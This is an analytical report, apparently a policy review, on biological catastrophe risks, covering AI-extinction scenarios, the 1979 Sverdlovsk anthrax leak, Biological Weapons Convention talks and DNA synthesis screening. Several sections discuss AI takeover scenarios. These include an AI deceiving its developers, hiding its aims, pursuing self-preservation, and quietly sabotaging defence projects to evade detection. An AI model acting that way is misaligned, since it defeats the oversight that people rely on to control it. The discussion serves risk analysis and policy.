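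The team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It also concluded that ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, since people could move towards the poles. However, deliberately producing a few hundred megatons of far more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

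The team also judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, though very difficult to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million.

The team considered it possible in principle for a disease to kill nearly everyone it infected, so the main obstacle is infecting everyone. Communities would cut themselves off once they realised what was happening. If one person in 10,000 avoided infection, 800,000 people would survive even a disease that killed everyone it infected. An AI would have to find and kill those people by some other means, after most of the economy had stopped working.

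Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need, and says the attempt would fail without any one of them:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people once society starts to collapse

The four steps on this list are correlated, so multiplying their separate probabilities could badly understate the risk. For example, an AI that can persuade people could use them to gain control of factories, and factories would help it operate without people. Vermeer gives no figure for the risk, and his team doubted that such forecasts are useful for policy.

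The requirement for an objective may also be easier to meet than it sounds. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains the thesis of instrumental convergence, that very different final goals often lead to the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. On this view, an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could come to treat people as an obstacle without aiming for extinction. The thesis is disputed, and it concerns what a highly capable system might do, not what present systems do.

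Developers are already trying to make AI systems more autonomous, and Vermeer notes that they have observed AI that can scheme and deceive. This is relevant to the third requirement, but it doesn't show that an AI intends to cause biological harm or is able to. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

Vermeer says that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This is reassuring about laboratory errors and response failures only as causes of extinction. Even a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not meet the study's standard. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis very hard to disprove. The team found two plausible routes to extinction, which most readers would consider good reason to worry.

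The study is also less informative about cascades than its range of threats suggests, because the team assessed each threat separately. The Sociable quotes the RAND report as saying that an adversary might combine several methods. If a nuclear war destroyed most hospitals, a less lethal disease might do more damage than it otherwise would, but three separate analyses can't show how much more.

Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Pandemic surveillance would be useful whether or not an AI caused the outbreak. He rejects halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. The study didn't weigh those benefits against the risks, so his conclusion is a value judgement that doesn't follow from the analysis of pathogens.

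### How *AI 2027* uses biology

*AI 2027* comes much closer to meeting Vermeer's four requirements than most scenarios. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote two endings, a "race" in which AI destroys humanity and a more hopeful "slowdown".

Biology first appears in late 2025, when an AI system knows enough to help terrorists and its developer assures the government that it will refuse. In October 2027, a leaked memo reveals that a later system has extreme biological weapons capabilities. In both places, biology is one of several signs of how powerful AI has become. Biology is decisive only in the race ending, where an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030, the remaining people are in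 its way, and it kills them with biological weapons.

By that point in the story, Consensus-1 has nearly everything on Vermeer's list. The company and the government trust it, it controls factories, and it can probably manage without human workers. The biological attack completes a takeover that has largely happened already. For a reader who doubts the ending, the earlier steps therefore deserve the most scrutiny, particularly how an AI could build so much so quickly.

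Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, accepts those earlier steps for the sake of argument but disputes the ending. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he calls the biological catastrophe "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. He points out that in the same fictional world, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that physical constraints that hardly slow the attacker should hardly slow the defenders either. An AI almost as powerful as the strongest one could fit the world's buildings with air filters and sensors in the time the strongest takes to cover the prairies with factories.

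This is a better criticism than saying that factories take a long time to build, because it holds for any estimate of construction speed, as long as the same estimate applies to both sides.

In his reply in the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that defenders with their own friendly AI could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons. But he expects one or two companies to hold most of the power by then, with no friendly AI close enough to compete. He fears that even a six-month lead would be too large. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another, but at least one would need a trustworthy AI, and he thinks the extra work of making it trustworthy would delay that company by more than three months.

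Tom Davidson, who took part in the discussion, was more optimistic. He expects physical infrastructure on the necessary scale to take years to build, so defenders six months behind would still have time. The two sides therefore disagree partly about the physical constraints that the scenario leaves out.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about whether people would notice an AI neglecting their defences. Kokotajlo thinks a hostile AI could run many impressive-looking defence projects while avoiding the few that would stop it. Davidson suggests asking human experts and the AI to list the 50 most promising defences separately. It would be suspicious if the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts found. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant, because an AI can differ from human experts for innocent reasons. He is probably right that one comparison wouldn't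 settle the matter, but the test would take little effort and would also expose an AI that was merely bad at the job.

Kokotajlo has since softened parts of the scenario. He told Buterin that events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the story, perhaps more like a messy war than a single biological strike. He also said that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. In November 2025, they added a note to *AI 2027* saying that they don't know when human-level AI will arrive. The year 2027 had been their most likely date, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

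The note is more a clarification than a retreat, but dates matter to the biological ending because, as Kokotajlo accepts, slower AI progress would leave more time to develop and install defences. He and his co-authors also thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes.

### Runaway AI with rich friends

The 2075 model's "runaway AI" also depends on concentrated power. The AI in *AI 2027* deceives the people who think they control it, whereas Undheim and Ahmad imagine AI systems with financial backers who know the systems' goals and agree with them. In their scenario, attempts to keep AI out of key institutions fail after 2050, and by 2070 a combined AI and human elite with an IQ above 250 governs the world. Undheim and Ahmad write that the impact partly depends on which social groups manage to control the AI and align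 their interests with it.

In that story, the AI is aligned with its backers, at least in that they get what they want. The systems also seem to have an agenda of their own, so misalignment with the rest of humanity is part of the problem. But making the AI perfectly obedient to its backers might change very little.

The other combined runs follow the same pattern. In the run that joins runaway AI to a climate disaster, elites, criminal networks and rogue states help AI enter secure networks around the world. In the monster scenario, humanity loses control in the usual sense, but only after elites turn powerful AI systems into weapons and give them full access to military, financial and government systems.

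Concentrated power can also make a biological hazard worse by changing who suffers from it. In the monster scenario, the elite drink water cleaned by synthetic biology while everyone else goes short, so the people best able to deal with the contamination have the least reason to hurry. Any technology that protects only those who can pay for it could have this effect, and the AI wouldn't need to understand biology for it to happen.

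The policy lesson therefore depends on what "runaway" means. If the danger is an AI that deceives its developers, governments should concentrate on testing, monitoring and the ability to shut systems down. If the danger is an alliance between AI and its owners, governments also need rules about who may own such systems, who can inspect them and who may connect them to water, power or health services. Tests of obedience would not detect the second danger, because the AI would be obeying its owners.

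Preventing a hostile AI can conflict with preventing a dangerous concentration of power. A single authority with control over all advanced AI might prevent a hostile system, but whoever captured that authority would have the kind of power the 2075 stories warn about. Kokotajlo tries to avoid this by favouring international coordination over a single dominant AI project. How well that would work depends on whether the countries involved can restrain one another.

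### One decisive blow or many small ones?

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

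The decisive and accumulative cases differ in how the damage happens as well as in speed. In the decisive case, it comes from one AI that can reach almost every part of society and that grows stronger with each success. In the accumulative case, many different AI systems, none of which has to be superintelligent or hostile, each damage part of society, and the effects compound where those parts interact.

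Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a story set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses have weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Faults in AI systems then spread to hospitals and communications, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

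AI-assisted bioterrorism is one of the background threats in this story, but the final sequence does not include an outbreak. An outbreak could easily replace the cyberattack as the trigger, or occur after the hospitals had failed. In either case, AI would contribute mainly by causing years of damage beforehand.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society starts with 100 points of resilience and collapses if a shock is at least as large as the resilience it has left. AI-related disruptions remove 6 points a year and repairs restore 4, so resilience falls by 2 points a year. The society would survive a 60-point outbreak before year 20, but from then on the same outbreak would cause a collapse. If repairs restored 6 points a year, resilience would stay at 100 and the society would survive the outbreak in any year. Preventing an outbreak in year 25 without increasing repairs would only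 postpone the collapse until the next shock of that size.

Most cascade scenarios are accumulative. In the run that combines AI and synthetic biology, a leak in 2037 weakens governance over many years, and another in 2067 completes the ruin. But Undheim and Ahmad's calculation doesn't model this accumulation, because it has no measure of resilience that declines over time and no threshold that a shock can cross. *AI 2027*'s race ending, by contrast, is decisive, even though misplaced trust builds up for years beforehand.

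Laboratory errors and response failures fit the accumulative view better, since neither needs a superintelligence. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes an effort to model a slow change of this kind. Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon, who also worked on the extinction study, are modelling the gradual loss of people's ability to make their own decisions.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

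Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do. But she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds. Without them, the hypothesis is hard to disprove, because a decade without a collapse is consistent with either a resilient society or one close to collapse.

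Health agencies could test part of it by measuring how long hospitals and laboratories take to return to normal after outbreaks of similar size. If recovery takes longer each time, resilience is probably falling. To blame AI for the decline, researchers would also need to show that recovery slowed more in places that relied heavily on AI tools than in places that didn't.

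## How does state weaponisation interact with accidents and AI?

The best-documented cascade from a state biological weapons programme happened in 1979 in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Anthrax bacteria escaped from a secret military site and killed people downwind, and the government blamed contaminated meat. AI played no part, but real cases are so rare that this one is the best available check on scenarios about states, accidents and AI.

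### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, count 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The official list that the Russian government used to compensate families has 68 names. The researchers left out three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man whose autopsy did. This evidence does not support early press reports of a thousand or more deaths.

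Local medical officials said the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers interviewed families, read gravestones and mapped where the patients had spent their days. Most had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that began at Compound 19, the military microbiology site. Livestock died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of Monday 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip were reservists whose classes at the neighbouring army base began that Monday.

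The cause of the accident is less certain. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. He also said that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That looks like a large overestimate, because only 1 to 2 per cent of the staff fell ill at a ceramics factory downwind of the site. At that rate, the whole city would have had 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

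| Link in the cascade | How well documented |
| --- | --- |
| Secret weapons programme | Well. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and defectors described it. |
| Accidental release | Well for the place and date. The cause rests on later testimony. |
| Concealment | Well. Soviet publications blamed meat, and the government kept foreign investigators out until 1992. |
| Delayed response | The dates are known, but not how many deaths the delay caused. |
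| Lasting mistrust | Well, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also damaged relations. |

### What the cover-up cost

The Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. Meselson and colleagues' case list gives onset dates for 50 of the 66 people who died. None of them was ill on 3 April, the day after the release, and 27 fell ill after 11 April. If the military had warned doctors on 3 April, doctors could have started giving people antibiotics before the first recorded case. Some of the 66 would probably have lived, though nobody can say how many.

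The false explanation also misdirected part of the response. Posters warned people about uninspected meat, and officials burned meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. But health workers also gave antibiotics to patients' households and, from mid-April, vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 eligible people in the worst-affected district. Much of the effort was therefore of some use, though it came late.

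If officers had told the doctors at once and lied to the rest of the world afterwards, fewer people would probably have died, but the diplomatic damage would have been much the same.

That damage lasted for more than a decade. The first rumours reached the West in October 1979, and fuller reports followed early in 1980, just after the invasion of Afghanistan (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). American officials accused Moscow of breaking the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet news agency replied that Washington was trying to spur an arms race.

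Both the intelligence agencies and their critics made mistakes. The conclusion of a CIA memorandum was correct, but it rested partly on the claim that military forces had handled the outbreak almost alone. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues found that soldiers had done little or none of the public health work. Meselson had told the US Senate in 1989 that the evidence favoured the Soviet account, but he changed his mind after he gained access to the city.

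The accident didn't end the programme either. Yeltsin said the laboratories had moved to another region, and Wampler and Blanton report that Moscow set up a new facility in Kazakhstan to replace the lost production.

### When a weapons programme causes an accident

Sverdlovsk closely matches the scenario that most worries Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19. In August 2026, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* quoted him as worrying less about a state deciding to use a biological weapon than about "an accidental release from a deliberate program". Jha has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded a company that aims to detect biological threats. His argument is still sound, because a laboratory can leak at any time during the decades a government may keep a weapon without deciding to use it.

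Suppose a programme has five laboratories, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of a release in a given year, which is Lynn Klotz's estimate for civilian laboratories. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one release is about 36 per cent. Military laboratories could be safer or more dangerous, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find out which.

Secrecy also makes the consequences worse, because a government with an illegal programme has a strong reason not to warn anyone. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the nine days lost at Sverdlovsk couldn't enlarge the outbreak. If cases of a contagious disease doubled every week, they would grow about 2.4-fold in that time. The timing of a cover-up therefore matters much more for a contagious disease, because a lie that starts on the first day does far more harm than one that starts after health officials have contained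 the outbreak.

If a weapons programme began working with unfamiliar organisms because of AI, a leak of one would be especially hard to handle, since the only people who could identify it might be under orders to say nothing. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

### When an outbreak looks like an attack

A government can also mistake a natural outbreak or a leak for an attack. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" against troops in Southeast Asia. Wampler and Blanton note that investigators eventually found the charge unsubstantiated. Washington had combined it with the true accusation about Sverdlovsk in a single case against Moscow, so each charge made the other more believable.

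There was also suspicion on the Russian side. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian general, said his computer analysis of the Sverdlovsk outbreak had favoured sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute as the explanation. He also said that nobody on the base, Compound 19, had fallen ill. But the official list of the dead, which the government compiled from KGB records, includes five of the base's residents.

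How officials interpret an outbreak depends on what happened before it. Suppose an outbreak has unusual features that are five times as likely in an attack as in a natural outbreak. In a calm year, officials might initially put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, and these features should raise their estimate to about 5 per cent. If a military crisis has already raised their estimate to 20 per cent, the same features should raise it to about 56 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same kind of outbreak could lead to an inquiry in one year and retaliation in another, even if officials reason correctly both times.

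Investigations are also slow. Meselson's team first visited Sverdlovsk thirteen years after the outbreak, but leaders in a crisis might have only days. If an outbreak starts a month before a confrontation, investigators have at least some time to collect samples and interview patients.

AI could produce false alarms about an attack and make genetic evidence harder to interpret. As scientists design more viruses with AI, investigators who find an unknown virus may suspect a laboratory sooner than they once would have. A natural-looking strain would not rule out an attack either, since a state could choose an ordinary disease to avoid suspicion.

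The UN secretary-general has a mechanism for investigating alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons. In October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of its rules, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the request is reasonable on its face because the core procedures date from 1990. A review could equip investigators to deal with AI-designed organisms, but it could also give governments that fear an investigation a chance to weaken the mechanism. Its value depends on what the sponsors propose.

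### When defence looks like preparation for attack

International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Biology is prone to this because defenders study the same diseases as attackers. An AI model that predicts which virus variants could evade a vaccine would help a country update its vaccines, but a rival might see it as a tool for choosing a weapon.

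Even after outsiders knew that a leak had happened at Sverdlovsk, they had difficulty telling whether the site was doing defensive research or making weapons. Meselson and colleagues estimated that only a small amount of material had escaped, which was consistent with defensive research. US intelligence analysts thought the release must have been far larger, and Alibek said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Yevstigneyev admitted that the institute had once built copies of American biological bombs. He said the purpose was to learn how to assess an attack, but the same workshop could also have built bombs for use as weapons.

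A simple calculation shows how secrecy can turn this suspicion into an arms race. Suppose country A starts ten research projects, and each country responds to the other's new projects with half as many of its own. Country B adds five, A adds two or three more, and the exchange ends at about 20 projects in total. Now suppose each side assumes the other has one hidden project for every visible one. B responds to ten visible projects as if there were 20, so it adds ten. A then does the same, and the race never slows down.

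A rival has some reason to believe that a country's programme is defensive if the country announces it and invites foreign scientists before the work begins. The same invitation looks like a cover story if it comes a year after the rival's spies have found the laboratory. Google DeepMind's bioresilience programme, which it announced in 2026, should worry other governments less than similar work in a classified military laboratory. However, published details of a country's defences can help an attacker.

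### Do states or individuals gain more from AI?

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a British biosecurity researcher, argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) that AI companies concentrate on a lone terrorist with a virus and leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They also object that testing whether AI helps with pandemic viruses reveals little about chemical weapons, explosives or diseases that don't spread between people.

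Hersman and Nelson attribute the gap to governments and companies holding different information. Governments have classified intelligence about hostile programmes, while companies know what their models can do and can see suspicious behaviour by users. They want partnerships in which people with security clearances can look at both.

Some of the work on AI and biology supports their complaint. Righetti's estimate of the annual risk, for instance, leaves out states. Nelson also helped write the risk chain in which a powerful actor is most likely to be behind a successful attack with many steps. But the article is more convincing about gaps in companies' tests than about what states are doing, because it gives no example of a state that has used AI for a weapon and opens with an anecdote about how much a chatbot told one scientist.

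Opponents reply that AI matters most to people who lack a state's resources. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would need an AI model to develop a new weapon when older biological agents would work. One participant in the Munich exercise likewise argued that states already have the experts they need. A former US health official told Axios that AI makes people with limited experience more likely to succeed in their experiments.

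Mauroni doubts that loners gain much either, because a chatbot can't help with some of the hardest practical steps. Terrorist groups may not want to try. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes them as often conservative, preferring cheap, reliable methods because a failed operation can destroy the group.

*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra, Frieß and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish language models, which mainly lower barriers, from biological design tools, which extend what skilled users can achieve. If that is right, language models matter more for weak actors, and design tools for states and other expert groups.

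Analysts also disagree about who receives too little attention. An article in War on the Rocks says AI's effect on non-state violence is relatively under-examined because national security thinkers tend to focus on competition between states. Both complaints could be correct, since AI companies mostly worry about their users and defence analysts mostly worry about rival governments. But shifting too much attention to states also carries a risk. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), senior Bush administration officials were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq before the 2001 attacks on the United States that they discounted al-Qaeda.

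Mauroni's argument is strongest against the idea that AI would make states more likely to attack. It does little to answer Jha, because a state programme can leak whether or not it needs AI, and one that uses only familiar diseases can still kill people nearby, as the Soviet programme did.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. It also bans holding biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans using such weapons in war. The convention makes no exception for AI-designed organisms, because its ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of diseases or methods.

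This means the convention still applies as technology changes, but it also makes compliance hard to verify. An inspector who found a dangerous bacterium in a vaccine laboratory would still have to work out why it was there, and the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia, China and the United States are among the five members that can veto an investigation.

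Negotiators tried to fill the gap in the 1990s with a legally binding protocol. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. Even so, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared.

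Without inspections, governments publish their own judgements of one another. The US State Department concluded in its 2024 compliance report that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes, and it raised concerns about China and Iran. Russia denies the charge. US intelligence agencies were more cautious in their 2026 threat assessment, quoted by Axios, where they wrote that China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to produce and use traditional biological agents. A country could have that capability without running a weapons programme.

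The American record on such judgements is mixed. Wampler and Blanton say that the US government, if anything, understated the Soviet programme, but it was wrong about yellow rain. American assessments are worth taking seriously as evidence, but they can't replace an inspection.

### Negotiations in 2025 and 2026

Since 2022, a working group of the Biological Weapons Convention's members has been trying to agree on ways to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics for the group, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and transparency. The group's mandate allows it to consider "possible legally-binding measures", according to a UN (2026) summary. The group works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

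The August 2026 session began with delegations refusing to confirm some paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. Russia pressed the group to consider its proposal on overseas military laboratories, an example of how one country's research abroad can look threatening to another. CBW Events also reports that Russia and Iran had raised objections in several recent sessions.

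By the second day, delegations had provisionally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the draft, but the remaining text contains the hardest disputes, and no country is bound by any paragraph until every country accepts the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes real progress on a new body to review science and technology, but says that rules on exporting biological materials and equipment remained deeply contested. The group has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. If that conference fails to act, the next one is not due until 2032.

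President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", but he didn't explain how it would work. An AI system could plausibly compare trade records, scientific papers and satellite images far faster than a team of analysts.

False accusations would be a serious problem for such a system. Suppose 10,000 laboratories could do weapons work and five do. If the system flags all five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will produce about 100 false accusations, and roughly one in 21 flagged laboratories will be guilty. Each false accusation could add to the suspicion that drives a security dilemma.

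Sverdlovsk suggests that AI would also be limited by access to evidence. Software could have matched the wind records to the victims' addresses in minutes, but the addresses came from a government list and from families whom foreigners could not visit until 1992. The American questions about legally binding terms make it less clear how the United States expects other governments to provide such access.

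Reuters reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, and the American announcement also described a channel for AI incidents. That description leaves open whether the talks will cover biology and whether a suspicious outbreak would count as an AI incident. The two governments would have to settle both questions before an outbreak, because in a crisis each might suspect the other of using the channel to hide an attack.

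## Which safeguards help whichever failure comes first?

A government with money for one new safeguard can look for a measure that performs acceptably in every scenario, even if another measure would do better in some of them. It can't simply prepare for the most likely disaster, because experts don't agree on the probabilities. Two published estimates of the risk from one type of influenza laboratory differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

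### A choice between two measures

Suppose two measures cost the same. One is a laboratory safeguard, such as better containment equipment, and the other improves emergency response in general. The table gives invented figures for the harm each would prevent. It also gives the regret of choosing each measure, which is how much more harm the other would have prevented.

| | Laboratory leak | AI failure | State attack |
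| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm the targeted measure prevents | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm the general measure prevents | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret after choosing the targeted measure | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Regret after choosing the general measure | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious rule called minimax regret picks the measure with the smaller worst regret. Here that is the general measure, with 3 against 4.

The rule ignores probabilities altogether, which is a serious weakness if the government knows anything about them. If *p* is the chance that the failure is a leak, the targeted measure prevents on average

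8*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 7*p*

and the general measure prevents 5. The two are equal when *p* is 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Above that, the targeted measure has the higher expected benefit.

The government therefore needs to know only whether leaks make up more or less than 57 per cent of the risk, not the precise probability of a leak or how the remaining risk divides between AI and hostile states. If expert estimates range from 20 to 40 per cent, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they range from 40 to 70 per cent, it is worth paying for research to narrow the range.

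The benefits are uncertain too. If the general measure prevents only 4 units of harm in each scenario, its worst regret rises to 4 and the targeted measure's falls to 3, so the cautious rule now selects the targeted measure. The break-even probability also drops to 43 per cent.

The example leaves out natural outbreaks, which a general response would also help with. If the targeted measure does nothing about them and they make up more than three-eighths of the total risk, the general measure has the higher expected benefit even if every other disaster is a leak. When Sabra and colleagues asked a panel of German-speaking biosecurity experts to rank several biological threats by concern, naturally occurring pathogens came first and the deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen came last. The ranking measures concern rather than probability, but it is a reason to include natural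 outbreaks when comparing safeguards.

### What each safeguard interrupts

We don't have such neat figures for real safeguards, but we can usually say which failures they interrupt. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Safeguard | Laboratory leak | AI failure | Terrorist attack | State weapons programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA synthesis screening | Hardly helps | Helps only if an AI system tries to obtain DNA | Can stop it early | Hardly helps, since a state can make its own DNA |
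| Managed access to biological AI models | Hardly helps | Helps only if an AI system needs a restricted model | Can stop it early | Hardly helps, since a state can train its own models |
| Outbreak surveillance | Limits the harm | Limits the harm if there is an outbreak | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Incident reporting | Helps prevent a repeat | Helps prevent a repeat | Hardly helps | Hardly helps, since a secret programme hides its accidents |
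| Stockpiles and rapid countermeasures | Limit the harm | Limit the harm if there is an outbreak | Limit the harm | Limit the harm |

Surveillance and countermeasures come closest to the general measure in the example. But they start to work only after people have been exposed, and they do nothing about an AI failure that shuts down a power grid without making anyone ill.

Safeguards also have to keep working when something else has failed. A surveillance centre that depends on a single AI tool could miss an outbreak because of the same fault that made the outbreak dangerous. Telephone reports from hospitals would be slower, but they would make the centre much more useful in that scenario.

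### DNA synthesis screening

Many biologists order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how suppliers such as his own company check orders for sequences associated with pathogens or toxins. If they find one, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to concern over the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software for voluntary use.

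Screening is attractive because it can stop an attack before anyone has a dangerous organism. Most of the evidence for it concerns whether software flags the orders it should. Biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can tell from the record how many screening has prevented.

Screening that relies on lists of known dangers also becomes less reliable as AI produces unfamiliar designs. Hanke and colleagues cite research that used AI models to expose a weakness in screening software. The software could be updated, and the designs didn't work well enough in laboratory tests. This is mildly reassuring, as long as people keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them.

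A separate problem is that participation is voluntary. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system", in which a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. He has a commercial interest in a rule that binds his competitors, but suppliers do have the incentive he describes.

The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by the health department's preparedness office, an earlier framework had already made buying from approved sources a condition of federal research funding. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what the replacement adds:

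- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers and report suspicious orders.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

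The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a future administration could revise it. Two bipartisan bills that would extend screening, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, were still pending in November 2026. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that the Senate bill would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever pays. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter supporting mandatory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

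The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposed regulation, includes screening rules for the European Union. It describes national rules as "divergent or absent", saying this raises costs for companies and weakens prevention. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, welcomes the proposal's controls on listed sequences. It wants governments to go further and license the people who may receive products of concern, much as they control the ingredients of illegal drugs.

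None of this was law by October 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers agreed on their position on a companion directive in June, but had only begun to debate the regulation. An Austrian parliamentary committee was still discussing the regulation as a proposal on 7 October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026).

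The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in 2024, but American rules may still influence British and European suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if suppliers must screen to sell in the American market, screening could spread worldwide without a treaty.

### Managed access to biological AI models

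Participants in the Munich exercise preferred managed access, which limits riskier models to users with a legitimate purpose, but few developers have adopted it or anything similar. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5 per cent, or about 16 models, had any safeguards against misuse.

Managed access works only while the developer controls the model. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone can then keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall it or see how people use it.

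For this reason, Hanke and colleagues want a review of risks and benefits before development begins. A review would be necessary if a developer could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability, or planned to train it on sensitive biological data. The reviewers could then recommend managed access or less sensitive training data while the developer could still easily change the plan.

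This would be difficult for a chatbot, whose abilities often surprise its developers, but scientists build many biological models for a single purpose they know from the start. Most developers of these models are academics, so funders could ask for the review along with the grant application. Hanke and colleagues expect it to apply to only a small fraction of models, because most pose no substantial risk. The review would work less well for broad biological models with many uses, because their dangerous abilities are harder to foresee.

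There is little direct evidence on whether managed access reduces misuse. The evidence for controlling data is somewhat stronger, since models trained without viral data perform worse on tasks involving viruses. Yet data controls were the least popular option in Munich, so policymakers shouldn't treat a safeguard's popularity as a measure of its effect.

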